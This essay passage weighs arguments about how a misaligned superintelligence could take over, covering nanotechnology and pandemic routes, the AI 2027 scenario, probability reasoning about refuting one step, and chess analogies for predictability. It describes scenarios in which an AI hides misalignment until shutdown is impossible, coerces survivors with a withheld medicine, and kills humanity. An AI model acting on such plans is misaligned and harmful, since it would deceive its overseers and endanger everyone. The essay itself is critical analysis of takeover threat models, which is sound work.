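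Yudkowsky agrees with the critics on this point. When people on LessWrong suggested that he talk about pandemics instead of nanotechnology, he answered that pandemics aren't a "locally valid substitute step" in his argument. An AI needs its own manufacturing before it makes sense to kill the humans who keep its computers switched on, and a virus doesn't provide that. The self-copying machines in his story do, and he thinks a superintelligence could also get manufacturing by repurposing algae.

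His reply separates two steps that takeover stories often combine. The AI has to be able to kill people, or at least stop them resisting, and it has to be able to replace the work they do for it. Evidence about the first step is of little use in judging the second, so even proof that a perfectly lethal virus was possible would not show that an AI could survive using it.

Yudkowsky also worries that talk of pandemics will make people think of films in which the heroes beat the disease and then hunt down the AI's hiding place. The commenter who preferred pandemics had found this less of a problem in practice than people's disbelief about nanotechnology.

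That commenter suggested that the AI could fill the gap by controlling the only supply of a medicine that holds off the disease without curing it. It could then force a small group of survivors to maintain its hardware and build its first factories. This plan avoids exotic technology, but a small workforce can't run the mines, chip plants and power stations of a modern economy, and these workers would have strong reason to sabotage the AI.

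Others think ordinary robots would be enough. One participant in the discussion replied that a moderately smart AI could not rebuild a collapsed economy with existing robots, but a superintelligence probably could. If so, a pandemic is a better substitute for nanotechnology than Yudkowsky allows.

Two commenters debated this in a separate LessWrong discussion. The sceptic expected the electricity grid to fail within days of a collapse, and thought that the robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months. The other asked him to imagine that every human dropped dead at once, leaving a single AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, with one chip to run on, a solar panel to power it, and two remote-controlled robots. Solar panels last about 30 years, and chips can last for decades. The robots could repair each other, build more robots from scrap, and collect chips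 and panels from empty houses and data centres. Each additional chip with a panel would run another copy of the AI. Making new chips from scratch would be very slow, but the AI would have plenty of time.

Once the sceptic realised that the solar panel didn't depend on the grid, he agreed that such an AI could slowly rebuild. He had been denying that an AI could quickly become independent of human industry.

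The thought experiment makes the AI's task easier in two ways. It assumes that a genius-level AI can run on one chip, whereas today's most capable models run on large numbers of chips in data centres. It also assumes that no humans survive. If RAND's 800,000 survivors were alive, and some of them knew what had caused the pandemic, two robots scavenging for solar panels might not survive a month. The more survivors an AI leaves, the more machinery of its own it needs at the start, so a weakness in the first step makes the second harder.

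### Building the robots first

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, addresses the maintenance problem by reversing the order of the steps. It has two endings. In the one where everyone dies, an American company racing a Chinese rival deploys a secretly misaligned AI called Agent-5. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it waits and makes itself useful.

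The United States and China then each build up their armed forces on the advice of their own AI. Both set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories and directs the human workers who build them. By the end of 2028 the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, which is supposed to serve both nations but serves the goals of the two misaligned AIs. The robot economy keeps growing until humans are in its way. In mid-2030 the AI releases biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities, and drones kill the few survivors in bunkers and submarines.

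This answers two objections. The AI no longer needs human maintainers, and it can reach the isolated communities that RAND considered the main obstacle. But the story now depends on a self-sufficient robot economy appearing within a few years. The authors estimate that the zones would double in size about once a year without outside trade, and faster with it. One of their reference points is a modern car factory, which produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory buys steel, chips and electricity from thousands of other businesses, and a self-sufficient economy would have to make all of those too. The authors acknowledge that such growth rates are hard to predict.

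In the scenario, the AI takes over mostly through lobbying, good advice and industrial growth, before it releases the pathogen. According to the scenario, December 2027, two and a half years before the biological attack, was probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their own future. By 2029 everyone in the story knows that the AIs could overpower them. If a virologist proved that the weapon couldn't work, that would refute only the story's explanation of the deaths, and the AI would still be in charge. titotal's question about why an AI with so much control over people would need nanotechnology applies to the pathogen too.

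### Would people defend themselves?

During a pandemic, societies close borders, wear masks, test people and develop vaccines. They can also prepare in advance. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about an AI-enabled virus, which led to proposals that included better biological surveillance, early warning systems and more intelligence work. Another RAND study examines which physical defences would protect the American population in near-worst-case pandemics until drugs or vaccines were ready. It assumes that officials act swiftly and that the public widely complies, so that it can assess the equipment separately from the people using it. Readers who find a pandemic story believable because they remember COVID-19 may doubt that assumption for the same reason.

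Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks *AI 2027* underrates the defenders. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he writes that "bio doom is far from the slam-dunk that the scenario describes". He argues that the scenario gives the attacker superhuman abilities but leaves the defenders with roughly what people have today. If AI can design a new disease in a few months, then other AIs should be able to help people detect it and protect themselves. He wants individuals to have AI systems that run on their own machines and are loyal to them.

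In the LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that nobody in this ending has any loyal AIs. The company wrongly believes it has solved alignment. An academic group or a small firm might work out how to build a trustworthy system in 2028, but it would be far behind by then, and the leading AI might sabotage the work through regulation or distraction. Another commenter thought it mattered more whether people in 2028 could tell a loyal AI from a disloyal one.

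Kokotajlo's answer is consistent with the scenario, but it makes the defence fail because of an assumption about alignment rather than anything about diseases. A reader who expects several AI developers to succeed at alignment, at about the same level of capability, has good reason to doubt the ending. If the reader instead expects them all to fail, they have to imagine a pandemic response in which the AI systems that read the test results, advise the health ministry and run the vaccine factories are helping the attacker.

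## What refuting one step shows about the whole case

Every step of a takeover mechanism has to succeed, so a critic who shows that one step is impossible has refuted the mechanism. titotal applied this to diamond nanofactories in the comments under his post, writing that "we only need one step to be unworkable" for the whole process to fail. The claim that a superintelligence could take over *somehow* is much harder to refute, because it is false only if every mechanism fails. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this when they argue, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it when many paths lead there.

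A critic and a proponent can therefore agree that a step is impossible and still disagree about how much this should reassure anyone.

### How far the probability falls

Suppose that a misaligned superintelligence exists and wants control. Call the named mechanism M, and let P(M) be the probability that every step of M would succeed. To keep things simple, assume that the AI certainly takes over if M works. Then:

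P(takeover) = P(M) + (1 − P(M)) × P(takeover | M fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term is the chance that the AI takes over by some other route if M fails.

Suppose a listener gives M a 10% chance of working, and thinks the AI has a 40% chance of taking over if M fails. The total chance of a takeover is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46. A chemist then raises a *local objection*, proving that M cannot work for a reason that doesn't affect any other route. P(M) drops to 0, the chance of a takeover without M stays at 0.4, and the total falls to 0.40. If the chemist's reason also makes most of the other routes look hopeless, it is a *general objection*. If the listener therefore lowers the chance of a takeover without M to 0.1, the total falls to 0.10.

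Critics often show only that a step is unlikely, not impossible. If the chemist had merely halved P(M) to 0.05, the total would have been 0.43.

A second listener could start at the same 0.46 for a different reason, by giving M a 40% chance and the other routes only a 10% chance if M fails. The same local objection lowers this listener's estimate by 36 points, to 0.10, compared with 6 points for the first listener. Much of the disagreement over nanotechnology seems to be between people like these two. The materials scientist who wrote *For FAI* was an extreme case of the first, since he doubted the nanotechnology but was fully convinced of the danger.

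*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a formula with the same structure to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The formula adds the probabilities of two paths to disaster, counting the second only in cases where the first has not already caused one.

### Ten routes that are really one

The number in the formula that is hard to estimate is the chance of a takeover if M fails. Proponents often support a high estimate by listing other routes to takeover, but a long list can be misleading.

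Suppose an AI has ten possible routes to takeover, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 65%. Refuting one route lowers that chance only to about 61%.

But now suppose that all ten routes require the AI to invent something new with hardly any experiments. There is a 20% chance that a superintelligence can do this, and if it can, each route has a 50% chance of working. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one works is now just under 20%, because the routes mostly fail together. A critic who proved that no mind could invent something new with so few experiments would refute all ten routes at once.

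These numbers are invented too, but they show why a proponent has to explain how the routes differ, not just how many there are. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that a conclusion about the overall risk must also account for alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities. If several routes could exploit the same weakness in human defences, they would be likely to succeed together.

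### Local and general objections

The objections to the nanotechnology and pathogen stories vary a lot in how far they reach.

| Objection | How far it reaches | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for placing carbon atoms won't let go | Local, to machines made of diamond-like material | Nanomachines made of something else, and every route without them |
| A plague leaves survivors | Local, to disease used alone, and mostly to the claim that everyone dies | Combined attacks, and takeovers that leave people alive |
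| Laboratory work needs practised hands | Local, to attackers who can't recruit skilled people | An AI that hires or deceives trained staff |
| New technology needs years of experiments | Fairly general, to any route that depends on a quick invention | Slow routes, and routes that use existing technology |
| Nobody would be left to run the power stations | Fairly general, to any route that kills the workers before the AI can replace them | Self-copying machines, or a robot economy built first |
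| Many AI systems would not cooperate | General, to any route that needs a large number of them | A single AI acting alone |
| Loyal AI systems would help people defend themselves | General, if enough capable systems are loyal | A world where none of them are |

titotal raised the objection about cooperation when a commenter asked him to imagine a million superintelligences working on nanotechnology. He expected them to have different goals, and thought that some would betray the plan in return for help from humanity. If he is right, this also damages Karnofsky's argument from sheer numbers.

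The need for experiments is the most important general objection in the table. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum used it against several takeover stories at once. He pointed out that the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and doubted that more intelligence could shorten such timelines dramatically. A commenter replied that a superintelligence might have many technologies to choose from, and would need only one in which thinking could replace most of the experiments. The reply is fair, but it doesn't restore the original probability, because the critic has still ruled out every technology in which thinking can't replace most of the experiments, and nobody knows how many are left.

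Whether an objection counts as local also depends on how broadly someone describes the mechanism. The commenter with the million superintelligences, Kokotajlo of *AI 2027*, disagreed with titotal about what is physically possible, but mostly about machines made of diamondoid. Leaving aside who might build it, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that a general-purpose, self-copying diamondoid nanofactory is possible, while titotal gave between 0 and 10%. When they allowed any material, Kokotajlo gave 95% for a machine dramatically more capable than ordinary life. titotal also gave more than 95%, but only for something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria, and he said he had no idea how much more impressive it could get.

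### Weak men and iron men

A critic who refutes the nanotechnology story and then dismisses the whole worry may be committing the *weak man* fallacy. *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (Aikin and Casey, 2016) describes this as one of several relatives of the straw man, in which a critic distorts an opponent's argument to make it easier to attack. The conference version, *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), explains that in a weak man the critic refutes the weakest of the opponent's actual arguments, then draws or implies a larger conclusion about the case or the person.

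The paper's example is an argument about local food. A supporter gives three reasons for buying it: it doesn't depend on fertiliser made with a lot of petroleum, it doesn't have to be transported across the country, and it keeps local farming alive. A critic argues that shorter journeys save very little fuel and calls the whole movement ludicrous. Even if the critic is right about the fuel, that doesn't answer the other two reasons.

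Émile Torres's use of "diamondoid bacteria" as a reason to dismiss AI risk fits this pattern well. titotal's own investigation doesn't, because he limited his conclusion to the one technology. *Don't Feed The Trolls* argues that attacking a weak argument is not wrong in itself and can improve a discussion. On its account, the attack becomes a fallacy when the critic uses it to end the discussion early or to make the opponent look unfit to take part.

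But proponents can't dismiss every attack on nanotechnology as a weak man. The supporter of local food gave three reasons, and her critic chose the worst. Yudkowsky himself chose nanotechnology and used it as his standard concrete example for years, so a critic who responds to it isn't singling out a weak example.

Proponents can also make the opposite error, which Aikin and Casey call the *iron man*. They replace a bad argument with a better one that the speaker never made. In the paper's example, the politician Eric Cantor denied in a television interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer knew this was false. A blogger then defended Cantor by making the much more defensible claim that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan, and accused the interviewer of dishonesty. This substitution made a correct criticism look like a misunderstanding.

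Similarly, a chemist might refute a claim about diamond machines, and a defender might reply that the speaker obviously meant advanced technology in general. The speaker may well believe the broader claim, and it may be true. But the chemist understood the original claim correctly, and the defender should admit that it was wrong.

### "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing"

Kokotajlo and titotal discussed whether Yudkowsky should have made the broader claim from the start. Yudkowsky had explained under titotal's post that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" because it made people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond structures. Kokotajlo asked what titotal would think if Yudkowsky just said "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal answered that he would "vastly prefer this phrasing", because it would convey what Yudkowsky believed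 without scientific terms that titotal considered misleading at best.

Strikingly, a physicist preferred the vaguer wording. A technical term suggests that somebody has worked out the details, but "nanofactory-like thing" doesn't lead readers to expect an existing design. The vaguer phrase also covers more machines, so M is more likely to work. This is a legitimate gain if the speaker never had a particular machine in mind, though it leaves a chemist with less to test.

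Kokotajlo's account of Yudkowsky's purpose supports the change. He said that Yudkowsky cited the literature to make it plausible that a million superintelligences could work out in a year how to build a nanofactory, not to show how to build one. titotal still doubted that they could, so the new wording settled the dispute about terminology but not the more important one about what superintelligences could do.

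### A mistake as evidence about the speaker

Unlike the listener considered so far, most people can't judge for themselves whether an AI could take over through hacking, persuasion or robot factories, so they rely partly on the judgement of whoever tells them it could. If an expert shows that this person was badly wrong about chemistry, it is sensible to trust the rest of the case less, even though the expert objected to only one step.

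In a LessWrong discussion of titotal's post, one commenter imagined a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows her that the boilers are fine, she says that the ship will hit a sandbar instead. She might be right, but the commenter thought that people should now believe her somewhat less. Somebody objected that the real prediction was sabotage, and exploding boilers were only one way to do it. The reply was that everybody would worry less if ten suggested methods of sabotage, supposedly the clearest ones, all turned out to be impossible, so ruling out one should also reduce the worry somewhat.

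Commenting on titotal's post, Jessica Wen, who had studied materials science, said she would be surprised if nanotechnology were the only proposed threat with serious engineering problems, and asked for similar investigations of the others. Kokotajlo also wanted those investigations but thought the inference was wrong. He called the failure of Yudkowsky's first guess, made as an amateur, "very little evidence" about what superintelligences could build. He argued that people in the nineteenth century could have predicted heavier-than-air flight without being able to guess how to build the aircraft.

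Kokotajlo is right that a bad guess is weak evidence if we would expect a bad guess either way. But if people can't guess how future technology will work, a plausible-sounding mechanism shouldn't have made anyone much more confident. So a proponent can't count the nanotechnology story as important support and then call it irrelevant once someone refutes it.

How much a mistake reveals also depends on how the critic found it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful speakers get 10% of their technical steps wrong, and careless ones get half wrong. If an expert checks one step at random and finds it wrong, the chance that the speaker is careful falls from 50% to about 17%. But if a hostile critic goes through ten steps and reports only that at least one is wrong, the chance falls to about 39%, because even careful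 speakers make at least one mistake in ten steps about 65% of the time. This is one reason to be wary of the sceptics Nielsen describes, who hunt for minor holes.

The kind of mistake also matters. Yudkowsky's use of "diamondoid" in a non-standard sense is little evidence of whether he understands how an AI might deceive its developers. His 1999 prediction that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 is more worrying, because it was a confident forecast about how quickly a difficult technology would develop, and the takeover story depends on the same kind of judgement.

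### Supporting the claim that there are other ways

If a critic refutes one mechanism, the proponent has to give some reason to think that others exist. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) offers one. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it might have many different advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough. A critic would then have to show that the AI would have none of these advantages.

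This argument supports a claim about scientific ability, but a takeover requires more than that. Thinking faster and being better at mathematics are different advantages, but an AI with either one might still have to wait for the same laboratory results or the same power station, so the routes could fail together.

Some appeals to other routes are argued much less fully. While discussing nanotechnology with titotal, Kokotajlo remarked that if building it took the superintelligences ten years or longer, they would probably have better ways of taking over. He also said that a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030. titotal called this "a very wild claim to throw out with no argumentation". Kokotajlo replied that he had only been giving his opinion, and offered to defend it once they had settled whether a million superintelligences could build the technology. It was reasonable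 to take the questions in that order, but much of the case would have remained to be argued even if titotal had conceded everything about chemistry.

Better support would come from routes that rely on different assumptions. Karnofsky's argument about numbers and resources doesn't depend on new physics, nor does a slow industrial takeover like the one in *AI 2027* depend on a secret laboratory. Both have problems, but mostly different ones from those of a nanofactory.

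### Choosing defences

Critics also have a practical reason to insist on a mechanism, because a government that wants to prevent a takeover would need different measures for different mechanisms. Checking orders for synthetic DNA might stop an engineered pathogen but would do nothing about an AI that persuades a president. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misaligned AI, human misuse, careless organisations and competitive pressure may each need different safeguards.

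Some of the measures even conflict. In a LessWrong discussion of several ways AI might take power, one commenter considered an AI that could rapidly build self-copying factories. There would be no time to respond once it began, so the commenter concluded that people should push for pauses in AI development beforehand. If a rogue AI instead armed a friendly dictator, the same commenter wanted other countries to develop their own AI quickly to match the weapons. Someone who knows only that a superintelligence would win somehow can't choose between these two policies.

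The formula also applies to defences, because perfectly blocking M lowers the total risk as much as proving that M can't work. For the listener who gave M a 10% chance, blocking it lowers the risk from 46% to 40%, which may not be worth much money. For the one who gave it 40%, the same defence lowers the risk to 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares are like the first listener but give the other routes a much higher chance, so they want to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They can justify that policy without naming a mechanism, but only with good evidence that the other routes would work.

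## Why a win can be predictable when the moves are not

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their confidence in the other routes on the unpredictable-opponent framing, an argument that doesn't describe any route. It compares humanity to a person playing chess against Stockfish, a program that beats every human.

### From Vinge to Stockfish

Half of this idea, that nobody can foresee exactly what a smarter mind will do, comes from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He never wrote the "important" sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent a rejection letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on an explanatory website that Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes Vinge's account. Vinge came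 to think that extrapolation breaks down once people create minds greater than their own.

An author can easily write that a superhuman character wins a war. Writing the character's plan is harder, because any plan the author can think of is only as clever as the author.

Yudkowsky built on this difference in two essays posted on consecutive days in October 2008. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If Yudkowsky could predict every one of Kasparov's moves, he could make those moves himself and play at least as well as Kasparov. Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can't predict them. He does know that Kasparov won't make a move that allows checkmate on the next turn, and that Kasparov will win.

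The next day, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he gave an example without an opponent. A friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any given junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and took different turns.

Arbital uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for this state of mind, in which we become less sure of an agent's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the agent gets smarter. The entry rejects the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than ours. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made the same argument in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, using Stockfish instead of Kasparov as the example.

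### Knowing the result without the moves

Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of Stockfish's moves correctly, independently of the other guesses. In a game where Stockfish makes 40 moves, the spectator's chance of guessing them all is 0.5^40, or about 1 in 10^12. Even a spectator who was right 90% of the time would guess the whole sequence in about 1.5% of such games. Both spectators could still be almost certain that Stockfish would beat an amateur.

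Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a philosopher of science asking how anyone can predict who will win a chess game without being able to predict the moves. Chess has no dice or hidden cards, everybody knows the rules, and the moves completely determine the result. It seems to follow that someone who doesn't know the moves should be equally ignorant of the result.

A person can know the rules of chess without knowing everything that follows from them. The rules determine which moves in a given position lead to a forced win, but there are far too many possible games for anyone to work this out in most positions. Stockfish can't do it either, but it computes more of what follows from the rules than its opponents do.

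A simplified game shows how a win can be predictable when the moves are not. Suppose Stockfish is already winning, and on each of its 40 remaining turns a spectator sees two sensible moves. One keeps the win and the other gives it up for good, but the spectator can't tell which is which, so they give each move a 50% chance. They also know from Stockfish's record that it finds the winning move 99.9% of the time. The chance that it does so on all 40 turns, and so wins, is 0.999^40, or about 96%.

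The spectator can be 50% sure that Stockfish will move its rook and 99.9% sure that it will make the winning move, even if moving the rook is the winning move, because the spectator doesn't know that these are the same move. Somebody who could calculate every consequence of the rules would know, and could predict the individual moves about as confidently as the result.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the spectator is not *logically omniscient*. As Arbital describes it, the spectator's belief about the outcome therefore isn't "fully contained" in their probabilities for the individual actions.

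This explains why the two beliefs don't conflict, but the spectator still needs a reason to expect good moves. A commenter under *Belief in Intelligence*, who saw nothing mysterious in any of this, offered one by pointing out that a thermostat is predictable in the same way. If somebody sets it to 20°C, we can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The temperature stays the same because the heating varies to offset these changes. Similarly, the driver turns left or right depending on where the car is, and would take another street if one were closed.

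I think the commenter is right, but knowing the thermostat's target lets us predict the temperature only if the heater is powerful enough for the conditions. On a cold enough night, a small heater will run constantly and the room will still get colder.

### Random moves are unpredictable too

Someone who can predict all of an opponent's moves can play at least as well as that opponent, but an opponent whose moves they can't predict isn't necessarily better than they are. A player who picks legal moves at random is about as hard to predict as anyone could be, and loses to almost everybody. A commenter under *Expected Creative Surprises* noted that Yudkowsky's description of facing a stronger player partly fits facing a random one. In both cases we can't predict the moves but can predict the result, and each surprise makes us more confident in that prediction.

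Yudkowsky had already covered a subtler version in the essay itself. He imagines estimating, for any chess position, how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move. A computer then chooses its moves at random with those probabilities. He calls this player RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov".

When Yudkowsky plays against RYK, he predicts its next move exactly as he would predict Kasparov's in the same position. But he expects to beat RYK easily and to lose badly to Kasparov. RYK has no chess knowledge beyond his own, and it uses that knowledge poorly, since it only sometimes makes the move he thinks is best. Occasionally it makes a terrible move that he gave a small probability.

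RYK's weakness doesn't come from its randomness. Another commenter imagined a computer that chooses at random from *Kasparov's* probabilities for his own moves, and expected it to crush both RYK and Yudkowsky. Its moves would also be unpredictable, but they would draw on a world champion's knowledge.

Probabilities can also be *well calibrated*, meaning that events given a certain probability happen that often, without containing any knowledge. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, somebody who has never seen a chessboard can give each one a probability of 1 in 37. These probabilities are well calibrated because exactly one of the 37 moves will happen, but they aren't useful for predicting which one.

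A surprising move can suggest either a good move or a blunder, depending on who plays it. Arbital compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, with a "RandomBlue" built in the same way as RYK. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates highest, so if it gives up its queen for no reason a spectator can see, the move probably has an advantage the spectator missed. If RandomBlue does the same, it has probably just lost its queen for nothing.

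We have to know something about a player's strength before we can tell whether a surprising move, such as giving up the queen, is a sound sacrifice or a blunder. The same is true when an AI does something baffling, because systems that are brilliant at some tasks still make silly mistakes at others.

Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. Even a perfect proof that nobody can predict what an AI will do would not show whether the AI would win.

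Unpredictability also makes it hard to say what a winning strategy would look like. Yudkowsky and Soares guess in their book that a superintelligence would use strange technology that people didn't think was possible, like the guns the Aztecs faced. King (2023), in *The way AGI wins could look very stupid*, guesses the opposite, pointing out that Deep Blue won with moves that looked ugly or absurd, and imagining a phone call about free mayonnaise that ends with a cult breaking into a Mexican armoury. King doubts the technological route because, if nanorobots worked, some human group would already be trying to take over the world with them. But nobody knows how to build them, which is enough to explain why no group has tried. Neither guess follows from Vinge's point about smarter minds, and people who rely on that point shouldn't put much weight on either.

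### Evidence of strength

In chess, the usual evidence of strength is an *Elo rating*, a number calculated from a player's past results. For two players whose ratings differ by D points, the weaker one's expected score per game is:

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The Elo formula uses the gap between two chess players' ratings to estimate the weaker player's average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. If the ratings are equal, the estimate is 0.5. At a gap of 400 points it is 1/11, or about 0.09, so the weaker player can expect about 9 points from 100 games, perhaps from a few wins and several draws. At 800 points it is about 0.01. At 2,400 points, very roughly the gap between a top program and a casual player, it is about one in a million.

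The formula uses only who beat whom, so it predicts the result of a chess game without any information about the moves.

The rating formula is crude at large gaps, though. People rarely play serious games against opponents 1,000 points stronger, so few results exist to check the formula there. The 2,400-point gap is inferred from a chain of players who each played others nearer their own level, and an error at each link can add up to a large one. Ratings for programs and humans also come mostly from separate pools of games. At such extremes, a casual player's best hope may be something the formula leaves out, such as a power cut, so "one in a million" is best read as "almost never".

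In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who isn't good enough to compete for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell them apart, so in any position he would guess the best move he could find, whichever of them was playing. His belief that Kasparov is better doesn't change his prediction of any single move, but it makes him expect the game to end in a position where Kasparov has won. If Mr. G were rated 250 points below Kasparov, the Elo formula would give Mr. G an expected score of about 0.19 per game.

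Yudkowsky can believe that Kasparov would win only because other people have watched Kasparov win. Nobody has a record like that for a superintelligence against humanity. The Stockfish comparison shows what would follow if an AI were greatly superior, but it can't show that an AI is. Anyone who uses it therefore needs other evidence of strength, such as how AI systems do at research, hacking or persuasion, or how much an AI could gain from thinking faster and running many copies.

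### What the argument needs outside chess

In the airport example, Yudkowsky says he has to know that his friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough. He leaves out two conditions that are too ordinary to need listing. A road must lead to the airport, and they must set out with enough fuel and time to reach it.

A similar list for a conflict between humanity and an AI has four premises:

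1. **The AI is stronger at this contest.** It has to be better than humanity at gaining and keeping control. A program could be far better than any human at chess or mathematics and still be bad at this.
2. **Its aim conflicts with ours.** The AI must want something that it can get only, or much more easily, by taking control away from people.
3. **The contest leaves room for skill.** Better thinking has to make a difference to who wins.
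4. **Its starting position is not hopeless.** The AI must begin with enough access and resources for its skill to matter.

In a chess game between Stockfish and an amateur, nobody has to argue for the conditions that make the win predictable. Ratings establish that Stockfish is stronger, the rules make each side's win the other's loss, centuries of play show that skill matters, and both players start with the same pieces. Outside chess, anyone predicting a win has to argue for each condition, and critics dispute how closely the world resembles a chess game.

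The third premise can fail completely. Arbital accepts that Vingean uncertainty may not hold in a very simple, closed domain, because people may already know the best way to play. In noughts and crosses, for example, anyone who has learned the game can draw every time, even against a superintelligence. Skill is also useless for choosing numbers in a fair lottery.

Even in a contest where skill matters a great deal, a player can also be in a position that no amount of skill could win. The chess engine Stockfish can't checkmate anybody with only its king left, and the best driver in the city can't make a 40-minute drive in five minutes. A superintelligence might be in a similar position if it were on a computer that nobody else could reach and had no way to influence anyone.

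The second premise, that the agent's goals conflict with ours, needs the most care because it is easy to miss. Vingean uncertainty lets us predict only that a very capable agent will probably get what it wants. That is bad for a chess player facing such an agent only because one side's win is the other's loss, whereas a passenger being driven to the airport benefits when the driver succeeds.

Yudkowsky explained in 2008 that he could predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov's goal. But in 2025 he and Soares argue that an advanced AI's preferences are "practically impossible to predict". If so, the comparison with Kasparov can't work in quite the same way. They rely instead on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals would use many of the same means. In Arbital's example, somebody who saw superconducting cables in a giant alien machine could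 guess that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted the electricity for. This kind of prediction is weaker than one based on a known goal, and it brings in the dispute between Thorstad and others about how far agents would go to gain power.

The unpredictable-opponent framing also depends on a chain of premises, each of which makes the conclusion less certain, though the chain is much shorter than that of a detailed takeover story. If a listener gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. A listener who disagrees can say which premise they doubt. This is more useful than arguing about whether you can predict a stronger player's moves, since it's true that you can't.

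### Hard calls and easy calls

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares generalise the argument into a rule for forecasting. They call a question about the future a *hard call* if nobody can reliably get it right, and an *easy call* if people can get it right when they approach it the right way. They think good forecasters mostly look for easy calls.

Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of their examples. Nobody can say which lottery numbers will come up or how a particular person will choose theirs, but we can easily predict that the person's ticket won't win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after the cube lands in hot water, but we can easily predict that the ice will melt.

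The authors think that how a superintelligence would attack is a hard call, but that whether it could defeat humanity is "a very easy call". They also decline to predict dates. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, another page of the supplement, explains that nobody knows where on a graph of AI progress the ability to kill everyone would appear.

The distinction is sensible, but the ice cube's melting is predictable for a different reason than Stockfish's win. Nearly every way the molecules can move ends with melted ice, so nothing has to guide them there. Coin tosses work the same way, as a commenter pointed out in a discussion of a 2012 repost of *Belief in Intelligence*. Nobody can predict each toss, but 1,000 fair tosses will give between 450 and 550 heads more than 99% of the time, even though nothing steers them toward that result.

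Most sequences of legal chess moves, on the other hand, would lose to a competent player, and Stockfish wins because it finds the rare ones that don't. A takeover is much more like chess than like melting ice, since almost no random sequence of actions would leave an AI in charge of the world. The physics example therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would win. That claim still depends on how good the AI is at finding actions that would work.

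The ice cube example better fits the book's argument that humans might be a good means to whatever goal a superintelligence ended up with, but almost certainly not the best one, so it would use the Earth's resources for something else. If nearly all possible goals really lead to the same outcome, we can predict that outcome without knowing which goal the AI has. *Book Review*, a largely favourable LessWrong essay about the book, calls this outcome "highly overdetermined" by default, but still prefers to say that everyone *probably* dies.

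Quirk also likes the distinction but complains that the examples from physics suggest the certainty of a natural law. Quirk searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve uses. Some have come true or are safe bets, such as the prediction, which someone could have made in 1975, that future chess programs wouldn't throw away their queens. Six are about what superhuman AI will be like or do, so nobody can score them yet. One had already failed. In 1972 it would have been an easy call that Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant whose plane broke up in mid-air, would die. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her in their last chapter as a reason for hope.

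Calling a prediction easy is not evidence for it. People can be sure that a lottery ticket will lose because they can calculate the odds, and that Stockfish will win because it has played so many games. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would certainly decide to, or that it wouldn't serve its makers. Whether the chance of that is 10% or 90%, Quirk would rather nobody built one.

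## Where the comparison with chess fails

Stockfish's win over an amateur is easy to predict partly because both sides start with the same pieces. A conflict between humanity and an AI would start unevenly, because people own the factories, power stations and armies, and also the computers that the AI runs on. Chess players have long tested how far skill can make up for a worse start by playing odds games, in which the stronger player begins with fewer pieces. At "queen odds", for example, the stronger player starts without their queen.

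### An amateur with an extra queen

titotal, the physicist who investigated "diamondoid bacteria", puts his own chess rating at about 1100. Stockfish 14 has a rating of about 3549, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. He took pieces away from Stockfish and played it online at its strongest setting.

| Stockfish plays without | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Its queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
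| Both bishops | About half the games won |
| One rook | About 20 losses before his first draw, and some 30 more games before his first win |
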